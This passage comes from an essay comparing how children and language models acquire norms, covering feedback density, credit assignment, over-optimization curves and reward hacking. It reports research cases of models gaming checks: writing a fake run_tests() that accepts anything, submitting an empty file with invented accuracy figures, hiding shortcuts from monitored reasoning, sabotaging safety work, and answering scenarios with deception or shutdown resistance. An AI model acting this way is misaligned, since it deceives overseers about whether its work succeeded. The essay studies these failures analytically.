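But models have learned from text written by people who do have social drives, and it is full of pride, shame, excuses and promises. *6 reasons* says that language models therefore behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward. A model can distinguish a security lesson from sabotage because the people who wrote its training text do. Byrnes doesn't take a position on whether this inherited behaviour would survive in much more capable models. Anthropic's experiment suggests that training that rewards cheating can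 damage it, and that a sentence of explanation can protect much of it.

Byrnes's pessimist fears that imagined disapproval will fade as a person repeatedly gets away with things. This could happen to a child, who learns a little more about what she can get away with each time she pushes in unnoticed. A deployed model with fixed weights doesn't learn this way from one conversation to the next, so its inherited tendency to avoid cheating can't wear off through use. An example of accepted cheating in its context can still override that tendency, as happened with Vaid's agents.

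## How much feedback each learner gets

A girl who starts to push into the queue at a bakery may feel her father's hand on her shoulder before she reaches the counter. A model may work for hours and then receive a single reward of 1 or 0. Even if the father and the model's developers wanted the same conduct, the girl would get more help in learning it. How often each learner gets feedback might therefore explain a difference that people usually attribute to imitation and reward. If so, models should come to hold norms more firmly when developers correct them more often.

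### Bits per attempt

Information theory measures feedback by how much it surprises the learner. A result that the learner expected with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. If a model passes a test with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries this many bits on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average is highest, at 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. When p is 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail and tell the model almost nothing, so the average is about 0.08 bits. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so a night's work earns no more information than a one-word answer. (These bits measure what a result tells the learner. The bits in Byrnes's example of the proof measured how far training had raised the probability of success.)

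Pretraining supplies a target at every token. If a model gives "queue" a probability of 0.2 and the writer used that word, the model gets 2.3 bits of information from it.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much less information per token a model gets from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 16 bits, but text soon becomes fairly predictable to a model, so he estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. For reinforcement learning, he assumes that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens and guesses that a long software task takes 1 million. At 1 bit per attempt, the reasoning problem provides 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining, and the software task provides 0.000001, 3 million times less.

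Ord points out that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less. He also notes that much of the information in pretraining isn't worth learning, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. His best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little of everything. If norms worked the same way, a model rewarded for waiting in one job queue might not learn to wait anywhere else. But Anthropic's experiment on cheating suggests that this doesn't always hold for dispositions, since rewards on programming tasks led the model to sabotage safety work, even though it was never rewarded for that sabotage.

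### Few bits, all about the task

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to this kind of argument, notes that reinforcement learning works much better than the arithmetic suggests. Models often improve greatly within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes within ten. The post says that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model a target at every token.

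The post's explanation is that most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. To predict a story set in a bakery, a model has to predict the weather and the price of rolls, and only a few tokens depend on who was first in line. A reward for waiting in line carries at most 1 bit of information, all of it about waiting.

This works only if the model is already close to the desired behaviour. For example, a model that can both wait and falsely claim urgency only has to learn which to do. So the scarcity of feedback in reinforcement learning doesn't explain well why a model might hold a norm loosely.

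*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the reply. The researchers limited training to 13 adjustable numbers in a model with more than 7 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it only to 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another comparison in the paper, which uses a baseline from earlier work, lists the same untrained model at 88.2% and a 13-number version at 91.8%.

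Morris and colleagues argue that SFT makes a model store every feature of a demonstration, whereas reward can, over many attempts, separate the features that matter from those that don't. If a model only sometimes adds a joke to its request, a reward for waiting will correlate with the waiting and not with the joke. The newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' experiment had trouble learning from examples which features mattered.

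Other results are less favourable to reinforcement learning. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a model to diagnose faults in AI training runs, using a program that graded its answers and gave partial credit. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 1,200 demonstrations, the model scored 0.785 on the hard problems. Fifteen updates of GRPO, starting from the original model, raised its score only from 0.311 to 0.314. Sixty updates produced no detectable improvement beyond SFT on familiar kinds of problem, and a gain of about a third of a percentage point on unfamiliar ones. The fine-tuned model mostly made the same mistakes in every attempt, so GRPO, which learns by comparing attempts, probably had little to learn from.

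Both papers measured only task scores. The 2026 post also assumes, in a footnote, that the reward is perfectly specified. If it isn't, the bits are just as well targeted, but they target whatever passes the check, which may not be the intended behavior.

### Which step earned the reward

A single reward at the end of a long attempt doesn't show which step earned it. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained to Patel in October 2025 that current methods barely try to solve it, and described them as "sucking supervision through a straw". If an attempt reaches the right answer, training makes every token in it more likely, including the wrong turns.

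Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and falsely claims urgency in four of them. Each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, with or without the claim. By luck alone, the attempts with the claim will pass more often than the others about 36% of the time, and GRPO will then make the model more likely to claim urgency. They will pass less often than the others equally frequently, so over many tasks the errors roughly cancel out.

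The effect of a false claim on reward doesn't cancel out over many attempts if the claim helps the model pass. For example, if the claim raises the chance of passing from 40% to 60% and appears in half the attempts, the average reward is 0.5, and attempts with the claim score 0.1 above that on average. Training therefore strengthens the claim, along with any careful code the model wrote in the same attempts. More attempts only make the claim's benefit clearer. Sparse feedback makes learning slow and noisy, but the model learns to make false claims because the reward doesn't penalize them.

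Karpathy thinks that people, by contrast, go back over a problem they have solved and decide which parts went well. Parents can do some of this for a child. *Natural Variability in Parent-Child Puzzle Play at Home* used home recordings to count how often parents removed a piece from the wrong space or pointed to a piece or space. Removing the piece shows the child which step was wrong, while pointing can show her what to do instead. If 16 spaces are open and equally likely, pointing to the right one gives her 4 bits of information.

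Developers have begun to assign credit in a similar way. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes working out the cause of a failure before training on it. The model learns from its own mistakes but not from failures caused by a fault in the computing environment.

### Value functions and emotions

A learner can also get feedback before the outcome by keeping a running estimate of how well things are going, called a value function. If V(s) is the reward it expects from situation s onwards, then moving to a new situation s′ produces a prediction error of

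r + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the girl expects 0.8 from her visit to the bakery. She steps in front of a man and he frowns, which lowers her expectation to 0.3. Nobody has rewarded or punished her yet, so r is 0, but the error is already −0.5. The error comes right after the action that caused it, so she doesn't have to work out later what went wrong.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, discussed with Patel how value functions could give a model feedback before it finishes a task. A chess player who loses a piece knows she has made a mistake before the game ends. Similarly, if a model spends a thousand steps on an approach that turns out to be hopeless, a value function could signal at that point that the approach was a bad choice. Sutskever said that value functions weren't prominent in current training, though he expected them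 to become so.

Sutskever suggested that emotions shape the human value function, and that evolution built this in. His evidence was the case of a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is weak evidence because Sutskever was recalling a single case from memory, and the damage may have affected more than emotion.

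The suggestion matters for norms because a value function learned only from outcomes adds no outside information and only signals the outcome earlier. If false claims of urgency usually work, a model's value estimate will rise as soon as it makes one, which encourages cheating sooner. An emotion that evolution has partly fixed could discourage it. A child who dislikes seeing the man upset has a reason to stop pushing in, even if it has always got her served faster.

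*On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on LessWrong, agrees that emotions resemble a value function but objects that they carry more information than a single number. For example, guilt and boredom might lower the girl's expectations equally, but only guilt would direct her attention to the man. It adds that emotions are themselves rewards.

Value functions may also be less necessary than this suggests. Sutskever himself said that a learner without one can do anything a learner with one can, only more slowly. One obstacle to using them, which Patel mentioned from DeepSeek's work on its R1 model, is that it may be hard to predict how a half-finished solution will turn out. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, developers have tried value functions with language models and got worse results than with methods like GRPO.

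### How often children get feedback

Byrnes guesses in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward produces signals thousands of times a day. Two thousand signals in 16 waking hours would be about two a minute. He counts times when a person is alone and does something her friends would approve of, so most of these signals could be internal, like the dopamine signals of a finch practising alone. Recordings of a family at home would not capture internal signals, so they could not confirm or refute his guess.

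External feedback is easier to observe. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* reports that in CHILDES, a large collection of transcribed conversations with children, words such as "right" and "yes" outnumbered "wrong" and "no" by about 20 to 1. If each of these words were feedback on something a child had done, they would carry only about 0.28 bits of information on average, but a "no" would carry 4.4 bits. Many of them must have been ordinary answers to questions, though, and the count doesn't show how often the children deserved the praise.

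Adults are more likely to correct a child who gets the meaning wrong than one who makes a small grammatical mistake, according to research cited in *Can Infinitival to Omissions and Provisions Be Primed?* If a boy says "I want go home", his mother will understand him and may just take him home. She might also reply "You want to go home?", which supplies the missing word without telling him that he left it out. Linguists call this a reformulation. Its value as feedback depends on whether he notices the difference.

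Conflict is another source of feedback. *Specific domains of early parenting, their heritability and differential association* reports a questionnaire in which 37% of mothers described battles of wills with their 18-month-old and 21% described frequent conflict. These figures show how many families had conflicts, not how many corrections each child received, and they depend on what mothers remembered and chose to report. Video can show more. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* used home recordings from the second year of life to examine what the conflicts were about and how strongly mothers insisted. Two children who each hear "no" ten times a day could get very different feedback if one mother gives up and the other doesn't.

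Children also get corrective feedback from the physical world. *Boo-boos as the building blocks of pain expression* reports that observers at an indoor play centre recorded 1.02 minor bumps and scrapes per child per hour among 52 toddlers. At that rate, even 12 hours of play a day would produce only about a dozen. Byrnes's figure is more than a hundred times as high, though it counts an adult's imagined approval, which is very different from a toddler's bumps.

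Models see more examples than children do. Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) write in *Wanting to be Understood* that language models get the equivalent of many hundreds of years of experience with language. That estimate is far too low for recent models. Apertus 8B learned from roughly 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a child would have to hear about 31 million words a day for a thousand years to hear that much.

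Xu and colleagues also tested what frequent feedback adds to listening. They pretrained a very small language model on about 725,000 words that parents had spoken to infants. They then paired it in conversation with Google's Gemini, which played the parent and scored each of the model's utterances from 0 to 100 for how understandable it was. After training with these scores as rewards, the model's utterances were easier to understand and more like a real child's, but the model didn't consistently improve at grammar or word meaning.

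Gemini's scores were both the reward and the measure of success, which makes the gain in clarity less impressive, although the comparison with real children's speech was separate. Xu and colleagues say that most of the signals real parents give are implicit, such as paying more attention when they understand, whereas the model received marks out of 100. In this experiment, a reward after every utterance mainly improved the qualities being scored, and the model learned most of its grammar from text.

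### Denser feedback for models

Developers can give a model more feedback by grading its steps as well as its result, but it is hard to find a grader that the model can't fool. Karpathy told Patel about a case in which a language model graded solutions to mathematics problems and the scores suddenly became almost perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the grader happened to rate at 100%. He thinks that training against such a grader may work for 10 or 20 updates, but not for hundreds. Using the same grader on each step would give the model more chances to find the grader's weak points.

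Some developers limit what can earn the extra rewards. For long tasks, *IQuest-Q1* restricts them to measurable progress and adds penalties for reward hacking and for breaking constraints. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes training a model first with frequent feedback on its reasoning and then with a pass-or-fail reward for its final answer.

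Feedback from a rubric, or list of criteria, can also carry more than 1 bit. If a judge answers ten independent yes-or-no questions about an attempt, each as uncertain as a coin toss, the answers carry 10 bits. But developers often add the answers up into one score, which carries only about 2.7 bits. A score of 7 out of 10 doesn't identify the three criteria the attempt failed.

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, because a teacher model rates each token that the student writes. In one common version, the student's credit for a token is

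log π\*(token) − log π(token)

where π\* is the teacher's probability for the token and π is the student's. Suppose the student is about to mark its job as urgent and gives that token a probability of 0.5. A teacher that gives it 0.05 assigns a credit of −2.3, at exactly the point where the false claim begins.

*Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with GRPO for three student-teacher pairs. The table gives average scores in mathematics and then programming.

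| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 / 40.0 | 44.7 / 59.1 | 23.8 / 39.7 |
| Teacher's rating of every token | 47.7 / 53.8 | 61.8 / 69.7 | 25.2 / 44.9 |
| Pass or fail (GRPO) | 51.6 / 60.0 | 64.9 / 71.6 | 27.4 / 51.9 |
| Both, on every question | 51.4 / 64.6 | 63.4 / 79.0 | 27.8 / 61.6 |
| GRPO, with the teacher only where the student kept failing | 55.4 / 67.1 | 66.9 / 82.1 | 28.7 / 63.5 |

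The teacher's ratings gave the student far more information than a pass-or-fail result did, yet on average they produced lower scores in all three pairs. Han and colleagues explain that the student quickly becomes like the teacher and then stops improving. The teacher also gives most of the student's tokens negative credit, which discourages what the student did without showing it a better way. And if the student has already made a mistake, the teacher may be judging the next token of a solution that can't work.

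They say that combining the two methods on every question is harmful. Two of their three results in mathematics fit that claim, but in programming the combination beat GRPO by 4.5 to 9.6 points. The best results came from using the teacher only on questions where all of the student's attempts had failed, which are the questions from which the student learns nothing under GRPO. This method also included some SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, so the gains may not come entirely from selective feedback.

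In a separate test, Han and colleagues trained a student with the teacher's ratings alone, and the choice of when to give feedback mattered more than the amount. The student did better with about 2,000 questions that it had failed and the teacher could reliably solve than with the full set of 57,000.

### Whether more feedback makes norms firmer

Han and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, but not whether a student stayed honest when nobody was checking. Their method would pass on a teacher's bad habits as efficiently as good ones. If the teacher gave the false claim of urgency a probability of 0.9, the student would receive about +0.6 credit for it at the token where a better teacher would have corrected it. Google accidentally penalized Gemini's written reasoning, which also gave the model extra feedback, and the model then took more shortcuts without mentioning them.

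Evidence about dispositions comes from experiments that kept the amount of reward about the same and changed something else. Giving Anthropic's models permission to cheat changed how they behaved in other situations, and the severity of a threat changed what the boys in Freedman's experiment did weeks later. Differences in the amount of feedback can't easily explain either result.

Children can also pick up a norm with hardly any feedback. The three-year-olds in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment objected to the puppet after watching an adult, though nobody had corrected them. A single correction can also carry a lot of information. "We wait behind the man in the blue coat, because he was here first" is about 15 tokens long, or around 45 bits at Ord's 3 bits per token. The girl can learn from it where to stand and why, because she already understands the words and knows what it's like to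 be made to wait.

One such correction a week would give her about 2,300 bits in a year. A model that made 10,000 attempts at a task, with an even chance of passing each time, could get 10,000 bits, possibly in an afternoon. So the child gets more information from each correction than the model gets from each attempt, but the model may well get more in total. A developer could give the model more information per attempt by replacing the 1 or 0 with a written explanation, but nobody has shown that this alone would make its norms firm enough for it to behave well when it thinks it is unobserved.

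The timing of feedback may matter more for dispositions than its quantity. However often the father corrects his daughter, he can do it only when he is with her, while she can feel guilt or the imagined approval Byrnes describes when she is alone.

Children also keep getting feedback all their lives. A girl who moves to a town with different customs will soon see people frown at her and can adjust. If a user tells a deployed model that it was wrong to jump the queue, the correction lasts only for that conversation unless developers later train on it. Dupoux and colleagues note that people have to build a new version of a model if the old one doesn't suit its surroundings.

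## How hard each learner is optimized

Differences in optimization strength could explain why a flawed reward leaves a child with a small bad habit and a model with a reliable way of cheating. Suppose a shopkeeper tends to serve whoever looks most hurried. A girl who comes in twice a week may notice this and fidget a little while she waits. A model that makes tens of thousands of attempts at a task with the same flaw will probably learn exactly which signs of hurry work, and show them even when it isn't in a hurry.

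### Measures of optimization

The simplest measure is the number of attempts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports more than 19.3 million attempts at programming problems over 325 training runs, or about 59,000 per run. A girl who queued once a day from the age of four to eighteen would queue about 5,000 times. Attempts and compute are both rough measures, though, because some attempts teach a model nothing. The rise in reward measures how much the model's score improved, but not what changed in its behaviour.

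To measure that change, researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the trained policy π with the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum is over every reply y the model might give, and log is the natural logarithm. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero. Suppose a model waits its turn 90% of the time and falsely claims urgency 10% of the time, and training reverses these figures. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. The opposite change, from usually lying to usually waiting, also gives 1.76, so the divergence measures how much the model's behavior changed but not whether it improved.

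### The over-optimization curve

Over-optimization means training a learner past the point where a higher score brings better results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of it in language models, using OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved.

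One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, needs no further training of the language model. It writes n answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score from the small reward model. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of that divergence, Gao and colleagues found that true quality, as measured by the large reward model, followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the small reward model's flaws lower it again. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

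| Number of answers to choose from | d | True quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing the best of about 150 answers works well. The formula predicts that choosing the best of 24 million would work no better than taking the model's first answer, even though the chosen answer would have a far higher score. This prediction, in the last row, goes well beyond the evidence, because the experiments went only as far as 60,000 answers.

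For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), whose curve turns down more slowly. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve the answers and to over-optimize them. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true quality against the small reward model's score.

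Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a high score can mislead. The first is random error. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally and follow a normal distribution, quality rises by only half as much as the score. The second problem arises when optimization reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this second problem mostly explains why quality eventually falls.

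### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits some methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The paper compared the divergence with how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for long answers did not prevent over-optimization in these methods and may have made it worse.

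Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no simple rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Let M be the number of pairs of answers that people, or a model standing in for them, have compared, and let K be the KL divergence that the developers allow. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K passes about log M, moving the model further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimization.

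Adding data therefore helps slowly. The experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, but log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6. If we ignore the constants in the formula, that rise means the developers could allow about twice the divergence and would get about 40% more improvement.

The rule fitted the experiments closely, but for the smallest reward model an improvement proportional to log M fitted almost as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for the benefit growing slowly than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning, but did not train a language model against the reward.

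### Whether more reinforcement learning brings more reward hacking

These smooth curves describe reward models, which can be slightly wrong about almost any answer. A program that checks code is often right until a model finds a loophole, and then the model's behaviour can change quickly. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, the model was told that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but it wasn't shown the function. It could earn full reward for code that didn't work by writing its own version of run_tests() that accepted anything.

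The researchers measured the training step at which at least half of a model's attempts involved reward hacking, and found that it could come earlier when the model made more attempts per problem. A larger group of attempts is more likely to include a rare trick. If a model tries a trick once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts includes it about 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6.2%. Each discovery earns reward, which makes the trick more common.

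The order of the training problems mattered as well as the amount of training. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict when hacking would become dominant, and used it to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these than with four more ordinary orderings of the same problems. Starting with easy problems tended to make hacking dominant sooner, perhaps because honest solutions to the hard problems left for the end were too rare to compete. A model that hacked more before training did not always reach the halfway point earlier.

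Comparisons between stages of training also suggest that reinforcement learning can increase hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment with a loophole and then gave them other programming problems. On those problems, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before training to 41% after SFT and RLVR. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 3% after SFT and 17% after RLVR. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the reward visible to models but did not improve performance on hidden safety goals, and sometimes worsened it.

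*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that had the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. In one task, R1-Zero had to build a prediction model in five steps. It read the program that would check its work, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

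The two models differed in all their later training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited no shortcuts on the standard tasks, although Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. But Thaman found that models that almost never exploited shortcuts on those tasks did so more often on harder versions, where solving the task honestly took more work.

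Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that reward hacks and loopholes in its own training had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company paused its riskiest reinforcement learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that exploits now tend to involve more steps, and more complicated ones.

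### Whether it brings more pursuit of power

Another worry about strong optimization is instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents will tend to pursue goals such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources because these help with almost any final goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for signs of this in copies of an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in training. Each copy was given the same 76 scenarios. In one, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics might disrupt it, and has to explain what it would do, including any steps people might not notice. Another model judged whether each answer showed deception, resistance to shutdown or similar behaviour.

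| Point in training | Share of answers showing such behaviour |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RLVR | 11.8% |

A developer would have concluded that reinforcement learning makes models seek power if they had stopped at step 200, but the opposite if they had looked only at the end. A larger model in the same family also showed less of this behaviour at the end of RLVR (22.4%) than after SFT (35.5%). Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code with checked answers gives a model little reason to seek resources or protect itself, and may narrow its behaviour to what those tasks need.

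The numbers are uncertain. At step 200, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so if later copies reasoned for longer, some may have reached the limit before describing a plan. The test also measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, which may differ from what it does when it finds a loophole.

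### When imitation moves a model further

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning can move a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, though people who worry about reinforcement learning often picture it as the stage that pulls a model away from its human-like starting point. They used both methods to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less of what they could do before.

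Suppose a model falsely claims urgency with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and asks a supervisor with probability 0.1. Its developers would accept either waiting or asking, since both are honest. If they reward both, the nearest policy that always succeeds keeps the two replies in their old proportion, waiting 75% of the time and asking 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.92. If the developers instead train the model to copy demonstrations of asking, it moves towards asking every time, and a perfect copy would have a divergence of 2.30. The divergence is larger because the demonstrator chose only one of the two acceptable replies.

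Reinforcement learning tends to find the nearer solution because the model learns from its own replies, so it mostly adjusts the probabilities of things it already does. To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model only on its own correct answers. The model forgot about as little as it did with GRPO. In a small experiment with images of digits, they calculated which demonstrations would require the least change. A network trained to copy those demonstrations forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

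So how far a model moves from its original behaviour depends more on how far away the target is than on whether the model imitates or gets rewards. Most of these measurements used the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's replies, so they can't be compared directly with Gao and colleagues' figures. The researchers tested general abilities, not whether models kept to norms, and they don't know whether the result holds for the largest models.

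Staying close to the starting model is also safe only if that model already behaves well. If the developers in the example accidentally rewarded false claims as well, the model could get full reward without changing, and would keep lying 60% of the time. Training it on demonstrations of asking would change it much more, in the direction its developers wanted.

### What limits the pressure on a child

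A four-year-old gets few repetitions, which limits how much any one reward can shape her behavior, though nobody has measured the KL divergence between her policy at four and her policy at ten. If she tries five excuses for pushing in and keeps the one that works best, she is doing something like best-of-5 sampling. On the made-up curve above, that is a distance of 0.9, where quality is still rising. She may learn that "I'm with my dad" works better than "I'm hungry", but she is unlikely to find an excuse that works on every shopkeeper.

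Her judges are also inattentive, and they change. An excuse that persuades her grandmother may annoy her teacher, so she gains less from exploiting one person's weaknesses. AI researchers similarly combine several reward models, which Aouad and colleagues list among methods that reduce over-optimization. A parent who sees through an excuse can also stop accepting it. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the reward model k times along the way adds βd log k to true quality. With β = 0.5 and d = 5, retraining four times would add about 3.5. But changing judges can make things worse if a child learns which parent to ask.

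A child's rewards also compete with each other. Pushing in gets the girl her roll sooner, but it may embarrass her brother, and she may prefer to stand at the back and look at the cakes. A model rewarded only for finishing its task has no competing reward during that stage of training, although habits from earlier training may still restrain it.

A child can also argue that a rule is unfair, and sometimes an adult will change it. When she is older, she can leave a job or a group of friends whose rewards are changing her in ways she dislikes. A model in training usually cannot choose its tasks. The inattention that keeps a child from mastering a flawed reward can also keep her from learning a good norm. These limits on optimization vary from child to child. A child whose parents reward only her exam results, and watch those closely, is under much stronger pressure than most.

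### High-stakes tests in Chicago

School tests show what can happen when such pressure increases. In 1996, Chicago's public school system began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low on a standardized test, and to put schools with too many low scores on probation. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob found that math and reading scores then rose sharply. But pupils did not make comparable gains on a state exam without these consequences. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and gave less attention to science and social studies, which counted for less.

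The state exam, like Gao and colleagues' large reward model, is a second measure that nobody was trying as hard to raise. The comparison isn't perfect, because pupils may have made less effort on an exam that didn't matter to them. In that case, their knowledge could have improved more than the state exam showed.

Some teachers went further and cheated. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped unexpectedly and whose pupils had suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. After the 1996 policy, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms, where there was most to gain from it, but not in others.

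The teachers were adults with jobs to protect, so the case offers little direct evidence of how children acquire norms. But it shows that people who have spent decades learning honesty can respond to a strong reward much as a model does. Most classes showed no sign of serious cheating, though the method could miss careful cheats. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, studied models that went on to cheat in at least half of their attempts. Teachers who cheated also risked their jobs and perhaps their self-respect, whereas the models faced no penalty and were rewarded every time they used the trick.

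### Correcting desires too little or too much

If strong optimization teaches a learner to exploit flaws, an obvious remedy is to stop optimizing earlier. Byrnes examines this remedy for future AI that learns in a brain-like way in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. As in his ice-cream queue example, observation teaches facts while reward shapes desires. Reward keeps adjusting those desires until they closely fit the reward function, including its errors. An AI rewarded by human approval might then want approval so much that it would threaten people to get it.

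Stopping the adjustments early causes different problems. The AI's desires then depend partly on what it happened to experience first. They may also rest on vague ideas such as "helpfulness", which could have strange implications in situations nobody anticipated. People can reconsider such cases by consulting their social feelings, but Byrnes doubts that an AI without similar feelings could do the same.

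Early stopping would work best if an AI learned what its developers intended before it learned the flaws in its reward. Gao and colleagues' curve fits this order, since quality rises before it falls. But Byrnes suspects that desires may form in the wrong order. An AI might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people's annoyance comes directly from finding out they were misled. It could then behave well up to the peak of the curve and still want the wrong thing. A limit on KL divergence does not solve this problem either, because it restrains behaviour, and a desire can exist for years before anyone acts on it.

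Byrnes thinks people escape part of the dilemma because their brains selectively stop updates. On his account, a child learns compassion mainly when other people are physically present, and does not unlearn it when they are absent. A girl who jumps an online queue for concert tickets never sees the people behind her, so she would not learn from getting the tickets to stop caring about people in the bakery. In a more extreme example, Byrnes says he would refuse to destroy a planet of distant, happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever know.

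A commenter argued that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and watched them suffer without objecting to slavery. If so, seeing suffering in person is not enough to make people oppose it, and their moral feelings may owe more to culture than Byrnes allows. That would also make it more plausible that a model could absorb such feelings from text.

### Whether strength matters by itself

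In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, the harmful term is βd², so the harm depends on both the flaws in the reward (β) and the amount of optimization (d). If β were zero, more optimization would always help. Halving β in the example from 0.25 to 0.125 moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 4, so choosing the best of 24 million answers would give the best result instead of no benefit. Thaman's results are similar. Closing loopholes in the test environments cut exploits by 87.7% without changing the models' training or making them worse at the tasks. This removed opportunities to cheat, but it does not show that the models had become more honest.

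*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) puts more weight on the path that training takes. It argues that hacking arises when updates drift away from the direction in which the model was learning the real task. In its experiments, runs without hacking kept a steady direction, while runs that ended in hacking turned sharply. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the order of the problems matters. But a flaw that lets hacking earn reward is still part of the explanation.

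Strong optimization can do harm without any error in measurement. In *RL's Razor*, models forgot earlier skills while improving at correctly graded tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray its partner, and then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one about sharing money. The reward measured the winnings exactly. It left out the partner's interests, but if that makes it flawed, so is almost any simple reward.

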